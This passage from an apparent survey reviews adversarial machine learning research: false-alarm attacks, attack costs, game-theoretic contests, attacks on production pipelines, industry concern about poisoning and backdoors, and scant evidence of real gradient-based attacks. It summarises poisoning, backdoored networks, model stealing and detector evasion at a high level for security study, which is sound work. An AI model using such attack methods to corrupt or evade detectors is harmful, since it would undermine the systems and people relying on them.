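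Concern about false alarms faded for a related reason. Image benchmarks count every wrong label equally, so their scores cannot reflect that false alarms in particular would make people stop using a system.

Outside image classification, attackers still had plausible reasons to cause false alarms. Biggio and Roli mention an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had fed false examples into VirusTotal, a shared scanning service, so that competing products would flag harmless files. Kaspersky denied it. The alleged attack combines poisoning, false alarms and a commercial motive, none of which fits a scheme that classifies attacks by target label and norm.

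Both concerns have since returned with newer systems. The list kept by Waseda University includes August 2026 papers on an attack that makes a safety filter reject harmless inputs and on a denial-of-service attack against speech models.

### What an attack costs and who would want it

Before 2013, classifications of attacks started from the attacker's costs and motives. Later papers mostly gave these only a sentence in the introduction. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that both used the standard rules to secure a real system and analysed who might attack it.

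Apruzzese and colleagues found the same gap in security conferences. Only three of the 88 papers gave a cost in dollars, and those figures covered only expenses. None measured human effort. Papers on attacks usually counted queries instead, and papers on defences measured the loss of performance.

A contest from 2021 shows why the number of queries is a poor substitute for an attack's cost. Participants had to get phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. If working time costs more than queries, the third-place attack may well have been cheaper, though submission times are only a rough guide to how long each team worked.

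Costs also affect which defences are worth having. Gilmer and colleagues point out that companies often deploy malware classifiers knowing that a determined attacker could fool them. Such a classifier can still catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers or send suspicious files to the right expert, although it would count as broken under the standard rules.

### Repeated contests

Spam filtering is a contest with many rounds, and earlier researchers had modelled it with game theory. Some looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Others used Stackelberg games, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds.

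The standard setting for image classifiers has only one round, in which the defender fixes a model, the attacker responds, and the researcher records the accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the order of moves matters a great deal. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect its outputs and train a detector on them, but the same detector may be useless if the attacker moves second.

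Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. This is the right test for a defence that has to keep working without being updated, but Gilmer and colleagues note that it does not show whether some of the detectors would have been useful against attacks already in circulation. Many of the original papers had not made clear which of these purposes the detector was meant for.

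Researchers had good reasons to move away from the older games. Biggio and Roli acknowledge that the games scaled badly to large datasets and that real attackers may not have the goals the games assume. A single round with a strong attacker is much easier to test and gives a more cautious result. But it gives little information about how quickly a defender can recover after a successful attack, which matters a lot to someone running a spam filter.

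### The system around the model

Image benchmarks test a trained network by itself, but companies rarely use one that way. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) compares research projects with working systems at Uber and Google. A researcher typically trains a model on a fixed dataset on one machine, while a working system draws on live data, checks it, retrains the model often and monitors its performance. The paper lists 15 components that an attacker might target, only one of which is the trained model.

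They also criticised CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for measuring how well an attack works on a model without accounting for where the model runs or what a successful attack would do there. For example, frequent retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the data, but it may also shorten the useful life of an adversarial example made for an earlier version of the model.

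Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block high-volume attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the result depends on several layers and is delayed, an attacker can't easily tell which change affected it. A decision-based attack, which needs a prompt answer to each of thousands of queries, would be very hard to run against such a system.

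Carlini (2021) made a similar case in a talk, urging researchers to attack real systems. For malware, he said research had yet to deal properly with attackers who have almost no query access and don't know the features or the model, and he added that "Lp perturbations don't matter".

### What continued or grew

The field was never only about small changes to images, even between 2013 and 2018. Biggio and Roli cite several lines of work that started or grew in those years:

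- Koh and Liang, and separately Muñoz-González and colleagues, extended poisoning to deep networks in 2017.
- Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoored networks the same year.
- Fredrikson and colleagues showed in 2015 how a model's confidence scores can reveal private information such as faces.
- Tramèr and colleagues copied models through commercial prediction services in 2016.
- Xu, Qi and Evans developed an automatic way to evade malware classifiers in 2016, so the older work on detectors continued too.

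Most of these papers appeared at security venues, so a reader who followed only ICLR would have missed them.

### What organisations worried about

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, from large companies to government bodies. They went through a list of attacks and asked each organisation which would hurt it most.

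| Attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Recovering private data from the model (model inversion) | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Physical adversarial examples | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so the table contains a small error, but it doesn't affect the main result. Poisoning and backdoors together account for nearly half the answers. Adversarial examples, the attack that dominated research, came close to last.

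This is evidence of the organisations' concern, not of their actual risk. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that the publicity around Tay had influenced the answers. The sample also included no makers of cars or drones, the companies with the most to fear from physical attacks. One security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic" compared with ordinary malware and fraudulent emails.

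*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes a later study in which Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 people. They too found little awareness of these threats, because practitioners prioritized getting the system to work over security.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, so companies have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

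Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that detects phishing websites with deep learning. In July 2022, the company's detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which then went to human experts. The researchers found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that had been around for decades.

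This sample contains pages that the detector classified with low confidence. An attacker who followed Biggio and Roli's advice would aim for a page that the detector confidently classified as harmless, and the experts would never have seen it. Incident reports are also incomplete, because a victim may see the altered input without learning how the attacker made it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot yet prove their claim.

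Published lists of real attacks, however, may overstate the threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a collection kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. In some, the attackers were academics with no malicious purpose, and it was unclear who else would want to carry out the same attack.

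The position had changed little by May 2026, at least for network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats, citing Apruzzese and colleagues, that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detection system. It reports no new incidents but explains why the attack would be difficult. Outsiders cannot see the model's gradients and usually cannot query the model. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change each one freely. According to the paper, blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, are the more practical threat.
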